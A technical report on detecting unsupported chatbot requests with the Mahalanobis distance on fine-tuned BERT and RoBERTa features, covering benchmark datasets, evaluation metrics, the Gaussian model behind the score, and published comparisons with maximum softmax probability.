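# Mahalanobis distance on fine-tuned transformer features and its Gaussian assumptions

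## Intent classification, unsupported requests and how detectors are measured

Intent classification is the task of working out which of a fixed list of actions a person wants when they type or speak to a chatbot or voice assistant. Researchers call the person's words an utterance and each action, such as checking a balance or setting an alarm, an intent. Many classifiers start from BERT, a neural network that learned general patterns of language by predicting missing words in text, and are then trained further on labelled examples of each intent. Users also make requests that match none of the supported intents. One way to detect these is to measure the Mahalanobis distance between the network's internal representation of a request and its representations of the supported intents.

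A bank's chatbot might classify "move 100 dollars from my savings to my checking" as the intent "transfer" and ask the customer to confirm the amount. If the customer then types "how are my sports teams doing", a plain classifier must still choose from the bank's list of intents, which has none for sports. It picks the one that scores highest, perhaps "spending history", and the customer gets a list of card payments. A detector that catches the unsupported request lets the chatbot reply that it only handles bank accounts, or pass the customer to a human. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, argue that such requests are inevitable because most users do not know what a system supports, and that catching them prevents wrong actions and gives developers ideas for new intents. They consider missing an unsupported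 request worse than rejecting a supported one, because a miss produces a completely wrong answer while a needless rejection only makes the user try again. Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, describe the usual fallback as a clarifying question or "I don't know".

One way to handle unsupported requests is to collect examples and train the classifier to recognise them as one more class. Larson and colleagues tried this with 150 supported intents. With 100 unsupported training examples, BERT labelled 96.9% of supported requests correctly but recognised only 40.3% of unsupported ones. With 250 examples, it recognised 59.2% of unsupported requests. A confidence threshold without the extra class caught 52.3%. Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019) argue in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for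 Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* that no limited sample can cover unsupported requests, because they have no boundary. Most detectors in this literature therefore learn from supported requests alone.

### From an utterance to a confidence score

BERT splits an utterance into words and pieces of words, assigns each piece a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every vector with information from the others. A classifier usually uses the final vector of a special marker at the start of every utterance, though some classifiers average the final vectors of all the pieces. Both methods give a single feature vector, *h*, with 768 numbers in a base-size model.

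A classification layer then turns *h* into one raw score, or logit, per intent. With *K* intents, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, write the whole step as softmax(*Wh* + *b*), where *W* and *b* are learned parameters. The softmax function makes the logits *z* into probabilities that add up to one:

p(y) = exp(z_y) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

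Fine-tuning continues training the pretrained encoder on the labelled intents. The usual objective is the cross-entropy loss, which for each training utterance equals −log p(y), where y is the correct intent. If the classifier gives the correct intent a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; at 0.01 it is about 4.6. Training adjusts *W*, *b* and all the encoder's weights to reduce this loss, so the feature vectors change too. In *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders*, Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues (2020) compared training only a small classifier on top of a frozen large BERT with fine-tuning the whole model. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 87.19% to 93.66% on banking queries and from 91.79% to 96.93% on a broader set.

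Cross-entropy loss has no term for unsupported requests. Lin and Xu (2019) note in *Deep Unknown Intent Detection with Margin Loss* that the loss also rewards correct classification without requiring utterances of the same intent to be close together or different intents to be far apart. Fine-tuned features may still form tight clusters, but this has to be tested, and much of the case for a distance-based detector depends on whether they do.

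The standard baseline, maximum softmax probability (MSP), uses no distances. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed it. MSP takes the highest probability in the classifier's output as its confidence, and 1 minus that value as the score for "unsupported". If a classifier with three intents produces logits of 6, 2 and 1, the top probability is 0.976 and the score is 0.024, so the request passes as supported. Subtracting 5 from every logit gives 1, −3 and −4 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A request that fits every intent badly can therefore still receive a high probability for the least bad one. The Mahalanobis score avoids the softmax step by working on *h* directly.

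### Near and far

The terms are easiest to define using an example assistant. It supports 50 of the 77 intents in a public set of banking queries, and lost cards are among the 27 it does not support, as in an experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

- **In-distribution (ID):** "I found my lost card. Am I still able to use it?" This matches a supported intent, linking an existing card.
- **Out-of-distribution (OOD):** "create a contact labeled mom". No supported intent covers it.
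- **Near-OOD:** "Could you assist me in finding my lost card?" The assistant does not support this either, but the request shares its subject and several of its words with the ID example.
- **Far-OOD:** "how are my sports teams doing". It has nothing to do with banking.

Whether a request is ID or OOD depends on the list of intents. If the bank adds a lost-card intent, the near-OOD example becomes ID. Nearness is a matter of degree, with no agreed cut-off. Many papers use "out-of-scope", "out-of-domain" or "unknown" for OOD. Zhang and colleagues use "ID-OOS" for what this report calls near-OOD. Their "ID" stands for in-domain, and reading it as in-distribution reverses the meaning of their results.

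### Where the test data come from

Four datasets recur in the experiments, and they differ most in how their makers obtained the OOD part.

| Dataset | Supported intents | ID training utterances | OOD part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 150, in ten domains | 15,000 | 1,200 crowdsourced queries, 1,000 of them for testing |
| ROSTD | 12 (3 in the coarse version) | 30,521 | 4,590 sentences written for the purpose |
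| SNIPS | 7 before holding out | 13,084 before holding out | intents held out of training |
| BANKING77 | 77 before holding out | 5,905 after holding out 27 intents | held-out intents, with or without queries from CLINC150 |

Larson and colleagues built CLINC150 with paid crowd workers. Some of its OOD queries came from workers who were asked for an example of a given intent but wrote something that fitted none of the 150. Others came from prompts on topics found on Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere, with at most four queries per prompt. Only about 69% of the queries from prompts aimed at OOD material turned out to be OOD, so the queries needed checking, and some errors remain. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) reports a plain request for today's weather forecast that was labelled OOD, although weather is a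 supported intent.

How close the OOD queries in CLINC150 are to the supported ones depends on which domains are supported. Larson and colleagues call them similar in style to the supported queries and often similar in topic, which is fair when all 150 intents in ten domains are supported. Zhang and colleagues compared 100 of them with single domains and found that only four were related to banking and none to credit cards. So for a chatbot that covers only one domain, the OOD part of CLINC150 is almost entirely far-OOD.

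Gangal and colleagues built ROSTD by adding OOD sentences to an existing collection of about 43,000 English utterances on alarms, reminders and weather. They showed annotators examples of every intent and asked for sensible, grammatical sentences that belonged to none. Two new annotators then judged each sentence, a third settled disagreements, and the researchers dropped anything shorter than three words. About a third of the remaining sentences are underspecified queries, and 28% are subjective questions such as "What color goes well with navy blue?". The original labels are hierarchical, so the researchers also made a three-class version, ROSTD-COARSE, by keeping only the top level, where "set alarm" and "cancel alarm" both become "alarm". The OOD sentences stay the same, so the two versions can be used to test how the number of classes affects a detector.

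SNIPS has no OOD examples. Coucke, Saade and colleagues (2018), in *Snips Voice Platform*, collected over 16,000 crowdsourced queries under seven intents, including playing music, booking restaurants and rating books. Lin and Xu turned it into an OOD benchmark by leaving some intents out of the training data and treating them as a single unknown class at test time. They kept 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents as known. Podolskiy and colleagues use the 75% setting, while Talur and colleagues keep five intents and hold out two. This takes little effort, but the test set has only 700 utterances, and the difficulty depends on which intents are held out.

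BANKING77, from Casanueva and colleagues, contains 13,083 customer queries in a single domain, and some of its 77 intents partly overlap. It has no OOD queries. Zhang and colleagues held out 27 randomly chosen intents as near-OOD and added CLINC150's OOD queries as far-OOD, to score the two separately. Held-out intents from the same domain are much harder to detect than queries from outside it. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) instead follows the 25%, 50% and 75% scheme, with five repetitions of each.

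CLINC150 and BANKING77 remain in use, and *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) reports results on both. It splits each dataset 6:1:3 into training, validation and test sets, while the 2024 work moves all 1,200 OOD queries of CLINC150 into the test set, so results reported on the same dataset may come from different tests.

### How to read the scores

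A detector scores each utterance, with a higher score meaning the utterance is more likely OOD, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. The most common performance measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD utterance scores higher than a randomly chosen ID one. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and random scoring gives 50%.

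The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) focuses on one class, called the positive class. With OOD as positive, recall is the share of OOD utterances that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged utterances that are OOD. The curve plots precision against recall. The chance level of AUPR equals the positive class's share of the test set. CLINC150 has 1,000 OOD and 4,500 ID test queries, so chance is about 18% with OOD as positive and about 82% with ID as positive. Talur and colleagues trained a detector on five examples per intent of ROSTD and report an AUPR of 58.55% with OOD as positive and 94.75% with ID as positive.

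The false positive rate (FPR) at 95% is the share of the negative class that falls on the wrong side of a threshold set to catch 95% of the positive class. Papers differ on which class is positive. If OOD is positive, the FPR is the share of supported requests the system rejects when it catches 95% of unsupported ones. If ID is positive, it is the share of unsupported requests the system accepts when it accepts 95% of supported ones.

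Podolskiy and colleagues report both columns. Their CLINC150 figures below compare two ways of scoring the features of a convolutional network (CNN, an older and smaller design) and of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT pretrained on more varied text. Lower values are better.

| Detector | FPR at 95%, OOD positive | FPR at 95%, ID positive |
|---|---|---|
| CNN, MSP | 26.4% | 24.4% |
| CNN, Mahalanobis | 16.4% | 27.8% |
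| RoBERTa, MSP | 11.6% | 12.5% |
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | 6.8% | 7.3% |

For the CNN, the ranking of MSP and the Mahalanobis score flips between the two conventions. A threshold that catches 95% of the OOD requests would wrongly reject 1,188 of the 4,500 ID test queries with MSP and 738 with the Mahalanobis score. A threshold that accepts 95% of the ID queries would let through 244 of the 1,000 OOD requests with MSP and 278 with Mahalanobis. The second gap is small beside the variation between runs (±2.8 and ±1.6 points), but readers shown only one of these results could still choose a different score. RoBERTa's ranking is the same under both conventions. The gap between the conventions can be far larger than it is here. For the five-example detector on ROSTD, Talur and colleagues report 37.95% with OOD as positive and 75.42% with ID as positive.

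Treating ID as the positive class has the practical advantage that a developer can set the threshold from supported requests alone. The convention with OOD as positive is a better fit when a wrong action has serious consequences, but setting its threshold requires a sample of unsupported requests.

Gangal and colleagues describe their FPR as the fraction of flagged utterances that are ID, whereas FPR usually means the fraction of ID utterances that are flagged. For RoBERTa with the Mahalanobis score in the table above, 306 of the 1,256 flagged queries would be ID, so their wording would give 24% where the usual definition gives 6.8%. Their results suggest that they computed the usual one, because they report 100% for MSP on ROSTD. That is impossible under their wording, since the flagged utterances include 95% of the OOD sentences.

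## How the Mahalanobis score is computed and the Gaussian model behind it

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the centre of a group, relative to how much the group spreads in that direction. P. C. Mahalanobis introduced it in 1936. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) turned it into a detector for neural networks, using image classifiers. The formula needs only a feature vector for each input and a label for each training example, so Podolskiy and colleagues could also apply it to fine-tuned intent encoders.

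### From training utterances to a decision

The procedure starts from a fine-tuned encoder and its labelled training utterances, and it changes nothing in the encoder.

1. Run every training utterance through the encoder and keep its feature vector *h*.
2. Average the feature vectors of each intent *k* to get its mean, μ_k.
3. Subtract from every feature vector the mean of its own intent. Multiply each difference by its own transpose, which gives a matrix, and average these matrices over all *N* training utterances. The result is the shared covariance matrix, Σ:

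   Σ = (1/N) × [sum over all training utterances of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ], where μ is the mean of the utterance's own intent

4. Invert Σ.
5. For a new utterance, compute the squared distance to every intent mean and keep the smallest:

   MD(h) = min over k of (h − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_k)

6. Reject the utterance as OOD if MD(h) is at or above a threshold θ.

For a base-size encoder, Σ is a 768 × 768 matrix. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature within an intent, and the other entries hold the covariance of each pair of features. Papers in this field usually omit the square root, so "distance" means squared distance from here on. Lee and colleagues also negate it, so a high value means high confidence. The definition has hardly changed since, and *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) still uses it.

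Eight utterances and two features are enough to do the whole calculation by hand. Suppose a chatbot supports "transfer" and "balance", and the encoder gives these vectors:

- "transfer": (1, 0.1), (1, −0.1), (−1, 0.1), (−1, −0.1)
- "balance": (5, 0.1), (5, −0.1), (3, 0.1), (3, −0.1)

The means are (0, 0) and (4, 0). Every utterance differs from its own mean by 1 in the horizontal feature and 0.1 in the vertical one, so the variances are 1 and 0.01. The products of the two deviations sum to zero, so Σ is diag(1, 0.01), the matrix with those variances on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its inverse is diag(1, 100).

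Suppose two new requests arrive, A at (2, 0) and B at (0, 0.5). A lies halfway between the means, and its squared distance to each is 2² × 1 = 4, so its score is 4. B's squared distance is 0.5² × 100 = 25 to the "transfer" mean and 16 + 25 = 41 to the "balance" mean, so its score is the smaller value, 25. B looks far more unusual than A, even though its Euclidean distance to the nearest mean is a quarter of A's.

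Step 3 pools all the intents into a single matrix, which is a weighted average of the intents' own covariance matrices. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) gives the weights, which are proportional to each intent's number of training examples. Pooling also helps make the matrix invertible. CLINC150 has 100 training utterances per intent, and the covariance matrix of 100 points can describe variation in at most 99 directions, so it can't be inverted in a space of 768 features. Pooling brings together 15,000 differences, which is plenty, but with only a few examples per intent even the pooled matrix needs shrinkage, a correction that pulls it towards a simpler matrix.

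A developer can add an intent later without retraining the encoder. Lee and colleagues compute the new class's mean and covariance matrix, and mix that matrix into the shared one with a weight of 1/(K + 1), where *K* is the number of old classes. This matches step 3 exactly when all classes have the same number of examples. They tested the method on images, starting with 50 classes and adding another 50 one at a time. The distance-based classifier scored 40.0% on their summary measure of accuracy over old and new classes, compared with 32.7% for a softmax classifier with a retrained last layer. Because the encoder is not trained on the new examples, a new intent whose features overlap with those of an old one stays hard to distinguish from it.

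### Setting the threshold

To set θ, a developer scores supported requests held out from training and picks the value that 95% of them fall below. Müller and Hein describe fixing this 95% rate on ID data as the typical choice for evaluation. CLINC150 sets aside 3,000 supported utterances for validation, so 150 of them would score at or above θ. Because the calculation uses no unsupported requests, it doesn't measure how many of them would be wrongly accepted.

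A threshold set from the training utterances' scores would be too low. Training fitted the encoder's weights to those utterances, and steps 2 and 3 fitted the means and Σ to them, so these utterances lie closer to their means than new requests do. With that threshold, the system would reject more than 5% of supported requests. The same happens if the validation utterances come from crowd workers and real customers write differently.

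### What the original detector added

The detector that produced the main results of Lee and colleagues had two more parts. The first changes every pixel of the input image slightly to reduce the distance to the nearest class, then scores the altered image. The researchers found that this separates ID from OOD images better. The second computes a distance at each of several layers of the network and adds the distances using learned weights. They learned the weights on a validation set that contained OOD images or, in a second version, images altered to fool the classifier.

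These two additions made a large difference. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), with photos of house numbers as OOD inputs, MSP reached an AUROC of 89.88%, the plain Mahalanobis score 93.92%, and the score with both additions 99.14%. ODIN, which adjusts the softmax output and the input image, reached 96.65%. Podolskiy and colleagues use the plain score on the final feature vector, and Müller and Hein write that image researchers now also use only the final features. The early image results are therefore a poor guide to how well the plain score works on text. Pixel nudging also has no direct equivalent for an utterance, since words cannot be changed by tiny amounts.

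### Gaussian classes give a softmax classifier

Lee and colleagues justified the distance with a model of the features. Suppose that a share π_k of requests belongs to intent *k*, and that the feature vectors of each intent follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. The intents have different means but the same covariance matrix Σ. Statisticians know this model as linear discriminant analysis. The density of feature vectors from intent *k* at the point *h* is

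p(h | k) = C × exp(−½ (h − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_k))

where *C* depends only on Σ and the number of features. The logarithm of the density is thus minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, plus a constant. Choosing the smallest distance means choosing the intent with the highest density, and a large score means a low density under every intent. This would not hold if each intent had its own covariance matrix, because *C* would then differ between intents.

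Bayes' rule turns the densities into the probability of each intent given *h*:

p(k | h) = π_k p(h | k) / [π_1 p(h | 1) + … + π_K p(h | K)]

The squared distance in the exponent expands into three terms:

(h − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_k) = hᵀΣ⁻¹h − 2μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹h + μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹μ_k

The term hᵀΣ⁻¹h is the same for every intent, and so is *C*. Both appear in the numerator and in every part of the denominator, so they cancel. What remains is

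p(k | h) = exp(w_k · h + b_k) / [exp(w_1 · h + b_1) + … + exp(w_K · h + b_K)]

with

- w_k = Σ⁻¹μ_k
- b_k = −½ μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹μ_k + log π_k

This is softmax(*Wh* + *b*), the classification layer of a fine-tuned encoder, where the *w_k* are the rows of *W*. The equivalence requires all intents to share one covariance matrix, because otherwise the squared terms in *h* would not cancel and no linear layer could produce the same probabilities.

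The cancelled term also marks the difference between the two scores. Write z_k for the logit w_k · h + b_k. Rearranging the expansion gives

MD_k(h) = hᵀΣ⁻¹h − 2z_k + 2 log π_k

where MD_k is the distance to intent *k* alone. If all intents are equally common, the Mahalanobis score is hᵀΣ⁻¹h minus twice the largest logit, plus a constant. The softmax probabilities depend on the logits only, and hᵀΣ⁻¹h, which grows as a request moves away from the origin in any direction, has no effect on them.

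In the two-intent example the "transfer" weights are (0, 0) with bias 0, and the "balance" weights are (4, 0) with bias −8. (The term log π_k is the same for both intents if they are equally common, so it can go.) Putting A and B into the formula gives these results:

| | A, at (2, 0) | B, at (0, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Logits for "transfer" and "balance" | 0 and 0 | 0 and −8 |
| Highest softmax probability | 0.5 | 0.9997 |
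| MSP score for OOD | 0.5 | 0.0003 |
| Mahalanobis score for OOD | 4 | 25 |
| Ordinary distance to the nearest mean | 2 | 0.5 |

Under MSP, A is the suspicious request and B is almost certainly a transfer, but the Mahalanobis score ranks B as more suspicious than A. The vertical feature has a weight of zero for both intents, so moving B up to (0, 50) would leave its softmax probability at 0.9997, but it would raise its Mahalanobis score to 250,000.

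Neither ranking is right in itself. A is a fairly ordinary point for either intent and hard to assign to one of them, so a clarifying question might be the best reply. If most unsupported requests land between intents, as A does, MSP will catch more of them. If most land where no supported request goes, the Mahalanobis score will. (Relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the marginal distance, sides with MSP on these two points.)

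### A softmax classifier does not imply Gaussian classes

The derivation starts with Gaussian classes and ends with a softmax layer. Using the score for detection requires the reverse inference, from the softmax layer that fine-tuning provides to the Gaussian classes that the score assumes. Lee and colleagues write only that the trained features "might also follow" the Gaussian distribution.

The reverse does not hold, because a classifier gives the probability of each intent at a point *h* but not how often requests land there. The same softmax layer is therefore compatible with any distribution of feature vectors. Suppose a single feature counts something, and the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, with a mean of 1 for "transfer" and 9 for "balance". A count of *n* is then 9ⁿe⁻⁸ times as likely under "balance" as under "transfer",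 and the logarithm of that ratio, 2.197*n* − 8, is linear in *n*. If both intents are equally common, a softmax layer with weight 2.197 and bias −8 for "balance" and zeros for "transfer" gives exactly the right probabilities. Yet the counts are not Gaussian, and the two intents have different variances, since the variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean.

The score can fail when the features are not Gaussian, even if the variances are correct. In the example of A and B, suppose that the vertical feature equals exactly 0 for 99% of supported requests of both intents and +1 or −1 for the remaining 1%. Its variance is still 0.01, and the means, Σ and the softmax probabilities are unchanged. But 1% of supported requests now score at least 100, while B still scores only 25, even though no supported request has its vertical value of 0.5. A threshold that catches B would also reject those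 supported requests.

There is also reason to expect unequal covariances. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) calls the shared covariance "implausible". A softmax layer compares *h* with each class's weight vector by an inner product, which depends heavily on the angle between the two vectors. The features of each class therefore tend to spread outwards from the origin in a different direction, and elongated clouds that point in different directions cannot share a covariance matrix. Kamoi and Kobayashi show this with a small network for handwritten digits, restricted to two features for plotting, where the contours of the Mahalanobis distance fit the classes badly.

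Lee and colleagues report some evidence for the Gaussian assumption. On three image datasets, assigning each test image to the class with the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the softmax layer, whereas generative classifiers, which model how the inputs of each class are distributed, usually do much worse when trained from scratch. This shows that the classes are well separated around their means, but it is weak support for a Gaussian shape, since tight, well-separated clusters of almost any shape would give a similar result. Later tests, such as those of Müller and Hein on image models, found clear departures from a Gaussian shape.

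### The distance as a sum over directions

Principal component analysis gives another way to write the same distance, and it makes the effect of Σ⁻¹ easier to see. The method finds perpendicular directions u_1, u_2, … along which the centred feature vectors vary independently of each other in the sense of having zero correlation, ordered from the largest variance λ_1 to the smallest. These directions are the eigenvectors of Σ and the variances its eigenvalues. Let a_i be the coordinate of h − μ_k along u_i. Kamoi and Kobayashi start from the identity

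MD_k(h) = a_1²/λ_1 + a_2²/λ_2 + … + a_768²/λ_768

Each term is a squared distance measured in standard deviations. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) interpret it as a one-dimensional Mahalanobis distance in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. In the worked example, the directions are the horizontal and vertical features, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. B is 0.5 from the "transfer" mean vertically, which is five standard deviations and contributes 25. The same distance horizontally would be half a standard deviation and contribute 0.25.

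A displacement of a given length therefore counts most in the directions where supported requests vary least. Euclidean distance doesn't correct for variance, so high-variance directions dominate it. One way to compute the Mahalanobis distance without inverting Σ is to rescale every direction to a standard deviation of 1 and then take the Euclidean distance. For example, multiplying the vertical feature by 10 moves B to (0, 5), whose squared distance from the origin is 25.

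Σ is computed from differences within intents, so each variance λ_i measures how much requests of the same intent differ along one direction. A direction in which the intents lie far apart can still have a small λ_i if each intent forms a tight cluster along it.

Averaged over the training utterances, every direction contributes exactly 1 to the own-class distance (the distance from an utterance to the mean of its own intent), whatever its variance. Kamoi and Kobayashi studied an image classifier with 512 features in which the nine largest principal components held about 70% of the variance. Those nine contribute 9 of the 512 points of the average training distance, and the other 503 directions, with about 30% of the variance, contribute the rest. Whether the small-variance directions help detect OOD inputs has to be tested by experiment. Errors in estimating λ_i also do the most harm in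 these directions, because the formula divides by λ_i.

### What the model predicts for 768 features

If the Gaussian model held exactly, each coordinate divided by its standard deviation, a_i/√λ_i, would be an independent draw from the standard normal distribution. The own-class distance, which is the sum of the 768 squared draws, would then follow a chi-squared distribution with 768 degrees of freedom. This distribution has mean 768 and variance 1,536, so its standard deviation is about 39. About 95% of supported requests would have an own-class distance between 693 and 847, and 95% would fall below 834. The score can be slightly lower than the own-class distance because it is the minimum over all intents, but the two coincide when the intents lie far apart.

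The average own-class distance on the training set always equals 768, whatever shape the features have, because step 3 builds Σ from the same utterances' differences. That average is therefore no evidence for the Gaussian model. A standard deviation far above 39, however, means that the features have heavier tails than a Gaussian or that the intents have different covariances.

Reading θ from a chi-squared table would also be a mistake. Even if the model were exactly right for the 15,000 training utterances of CLINC150, errors in estimating the means and Σ would raise the average own-class distance of new supported requests to about 826, and the table's threshold of 834 would reject roughly four in ten of them. Held-out scores already include the effect of these errors, so they give a usable threshold even when the model is wrong.

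A displacement like B's also stands out less as the number of features grows. In two dimensions the model predicts an average score of 2, and only about one supported request in 270,000 would be as far from its own mean as B. If B had another 766 features, in which it varied just as supported requests do, its score would average 25 + 766 = 791, against 768 for a supported request, a difference of less than one standard deviation. With the threshold at 834, the detector would reject such a request about 14% of the time. To stand out among 768 features, an OOD request must lie much further away in a few directions or moderately far away in many.

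## Results with fine-tuned and with unmodified encoders

The Mahalanobis score can detect unsupported requests only if the encoder places them far enough from the intent means. In experiments on intents, the score works best on fine-tuned encoders. When the unsupported text comes from a different source, such as film reviews instead of newsgroup posts, the same encoder usually does better before fine-tuning.

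### Recurrent encoders

Xu, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Deep Generative Distance-Based Classifier for Out-of-Domain Detection with Mahalanobis Space*, applied the score to a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads an utterance word by word in both directions. Only its word vectors were pretrained. They trained the network with a margin loss, which requires the correct intent to score higher than the others by a fixed gap. Following the scheme of Lin and Xu, they treated 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents as known and ran each setting ten times, each with a different random choice of known intents.

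They measure F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on the unknown intents. The results are for the 150 intents of CLINC150, without its OOD queries. The last row is the calculated F1 of a detector that flags every query.

| Score | 25% known | 50% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 91.4 | 84.4 | 65.1 |
| Euclidean distance | 91.1 | 84.2 | 64.5 |
| Local outlier factor (better of two versions) | 91.3 | 83.3 | 63.5 |
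| MSP, threshold 0.5 | 0.0 | 21.3 | 40.4 |
| Flag everything | 86 | 67 | 40 |

Xu and colleagues attribute the fall from left to right to growing overlap in meaning between known and unknown intents. The last row suggests a simpler cause for much of it. With 25% of intents known, about three quarters of the test queries are unknown, so even a useless detector gets a high F1. The zero for MSP is misleading because Xu and colleagues fixed its threshold at 0.5, and almost no unknown query received a top probability below that. This shows that 0.5 is a bad threshold for an overconfident classifier, but it is little evidence of how well MSP ranks queries.

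The comparison between the two distances is fairer, and the gap is small. Mahalanobis distance did clearly better on SNIPS with 25% of intents known (89.2 against 85.6). On ATIS, a set of flight-booking queries with 18 intents, Euclidean distance did better with 50% known (75.4 against 72.8) and with 75% known (43.7 against 42.1). In contrast, Podolskiy and colleagues found that every version of Mahalanobis distance beat Euclidean distance by a wide margin with fine-tuned transformers. The two papers use different encoders and training losses, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

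Xu and colleagues also tried adding a class for unsupported requests, as Larson and colleagues had. With 75% of intents known and 4,000 labelled unsupported examples, this method reached an F1 of 78.9 on unknown intents, compared with 65.7 for the Mahalanobis detector. However, its F1 on known intents was 46.1, compared with 79.6 for the Mahalanobis detector.

### Fine-tuned transformers

Podolskiy and colleagues tested base, large and distilled versions of BERT and RoBERTa. A distilled model is a small model trained to imitate a larger one. For comparison, they also tested a CNN, an LSTM and a bag-of-words model, which only counts words. They trained each model to classify the supported intents and tuned its settings only for accuracy on that task, so unsupported requests had no influence on training. For the neural networks, they computed both scores from the same classifier.

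Another baseline, from Gangal and colleagues, compares the probabilities that two language models assign to an utterance. One model is trained on the supported requests and the other on the same requests with random noise mixed in. The method flags an utterance as suspicious if the first model's probability for it is not much higher than the second's.

Each result is an average of ten runs. The table gives the RoBERTa results with their spread. FPR is the share of supported requests that the system would reject.

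| Dataset | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, Mahalanobis | FPR at 95%, MSP | FPR at 95%, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 97.1 ± 0.6 | 98.4 ± 0.1 | 11.6 ± 2.4 | 6.8 ± 0.8 |
| ROSTD | 99.3 ± 0.2 | 99.8 ± 0.1 | 2.2 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.4 |
| ROSTD-COARSE | 99.2 ± 0.5 | 99.8 ± 0.1 | 0.6 ± 0.5 | 0.2 ± 0.1 |
| SNIPS, 75% known | 95.3 ± 2.8 | 97.6 ± 1.9 | 25.5 ± 22.3 | 12.3 ± 10.3 |

RoBERTa with the Mahalanobis score had the best average on every dataset and every measure. The likelihood ratio reached an AUROC of 91.4% on CLINC150, 97.7% on ROSTD and 83.5% on SNIPS.

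The SNIPS result is the least certain. Podolskiy and colleagues averaged over different choices of held-out intents, and the test is much harder when only one of two similar search intents is supported. The spread of the MSP figure is almost as large as the figure itself. Both scores were computed on the same splits, so the difference between them could vary less than either score, but the published table gives only the spread of each.

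The CNN results show how much the distance depends on the features. The Mahalanobis score raised the CNN's AUROC from 95.2% to 98.1% on ROSTD and from 94.1% to 95.2% on CLINC150. On SNIPS it lowered the AUROC from 93.7% to 87.1%, with a spread of 9.4 points, and raised the FPR from 24.4% to 49.3%. Podolskiy and colleagues attribute RoBERTa's advantage to its fine-tuned features, in which the intents form compact, well-separated clusters.

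On CLINC150, the choice of encoder mattered more than the choice of score. Replacing the CNN with RoBERTa while keeping MSP cut the FPR by 14.8 points, and then replacing MSP with the Mahalanobis score cut it by another 4.8 points. BERT-base with the Mahalanobis score (AUROC 97.3%, FPR 10.9%) performed about as well as RoBERTa with MSP.

### How large the gain over MSP is

On CLINC150 the Mahalanobis score raises AUROC by 1.3 points, from 97.1% to 98.4%, and cuts the FPR by about 40%. The two gains are similar as relative reductions in error, although 1.3 points sounds small. The gap between AUROC and 100% is the share of random pairs of an unsupported and a supported request that are in the wrong order. This share falls from 2.9% to 1.6%, a cut of 45%. On SNIPS, misordered pairs fall by 49% and the FPR by 52%.

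With a threshold that catches 95% of the unsupported queries in CLINC150, a chatbot using MSP would wrongly reject 522 of the 4,500 supported queries, while one using the Mahalanobis score would reject 306. With a threshold that accepts 95% of the supported queries, MSP would let through 125 of the 1,000 unsupported queries, and the Mahalanobis score would let through 73.

The size of the gain varies between laboratories. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports both scores on RoBERTa-base, averaged over five random seeds. Its FPR is the share of unsupported requests that the system accepts, so the table puts it beside the matching column from Podolskiy and colleagues.

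| | CLINC150, MSP | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | ROSTD, MSP | ROSTD, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podolskiy and colleagues | 12.5% | 7.3% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| Chen, Yang and colleagues | 19.1% | 12.3% | 51.2% | 1.1% |

On CLINC150 both sets of errors are higher in the second row, but the relative gain is similar. On ROSTD the Mahalanobis results agree almost exactly, but the AUROC for MSP is 99.3% in one paper and 75.4% in the other. The classifier of Chen, Yang and colleagues still labelled 99.2% of the supported ROSTD requests correctly. The two groups may have trained for different lengths of time or used different model sizes, and it's unclear which difference matters. The disagreement on ROSTD is some evidence that MSP is the more fragile of the two scores. The ten-run spreads of Podolskiy and colleagues on CLINC150 also support this, at ±0.6 for MSP and ±0.1 for Mahalanobis.

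The ranking does not hold for images. *MahaVar* (2026) reports average AUROCs across six sets of OOD images of 66.9% for the plain Mahalanobis score and 78.7% for MSP. Mahalanobis++, the variant by Müller and Hein that normalises the features first, reaches 82.8%. The plain score's advantage over MSP therefore depends on the encoder and data, so a developer should check it on their own model.

### Model size, pretraining and distillation

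Podolskiy and colleagues found that larger models detected unsupported requests better on CLINC150, and slightly better on ROSTD. Distillation made detection with MSP worse but hardly affected detection with the Mahalanobis score, which is useful for a voice assistant that has to run on a small device. RoBERTa also did better than BERT, and Podolskiy and colleagues suggest this is because its pretraining data are larger and more varied.

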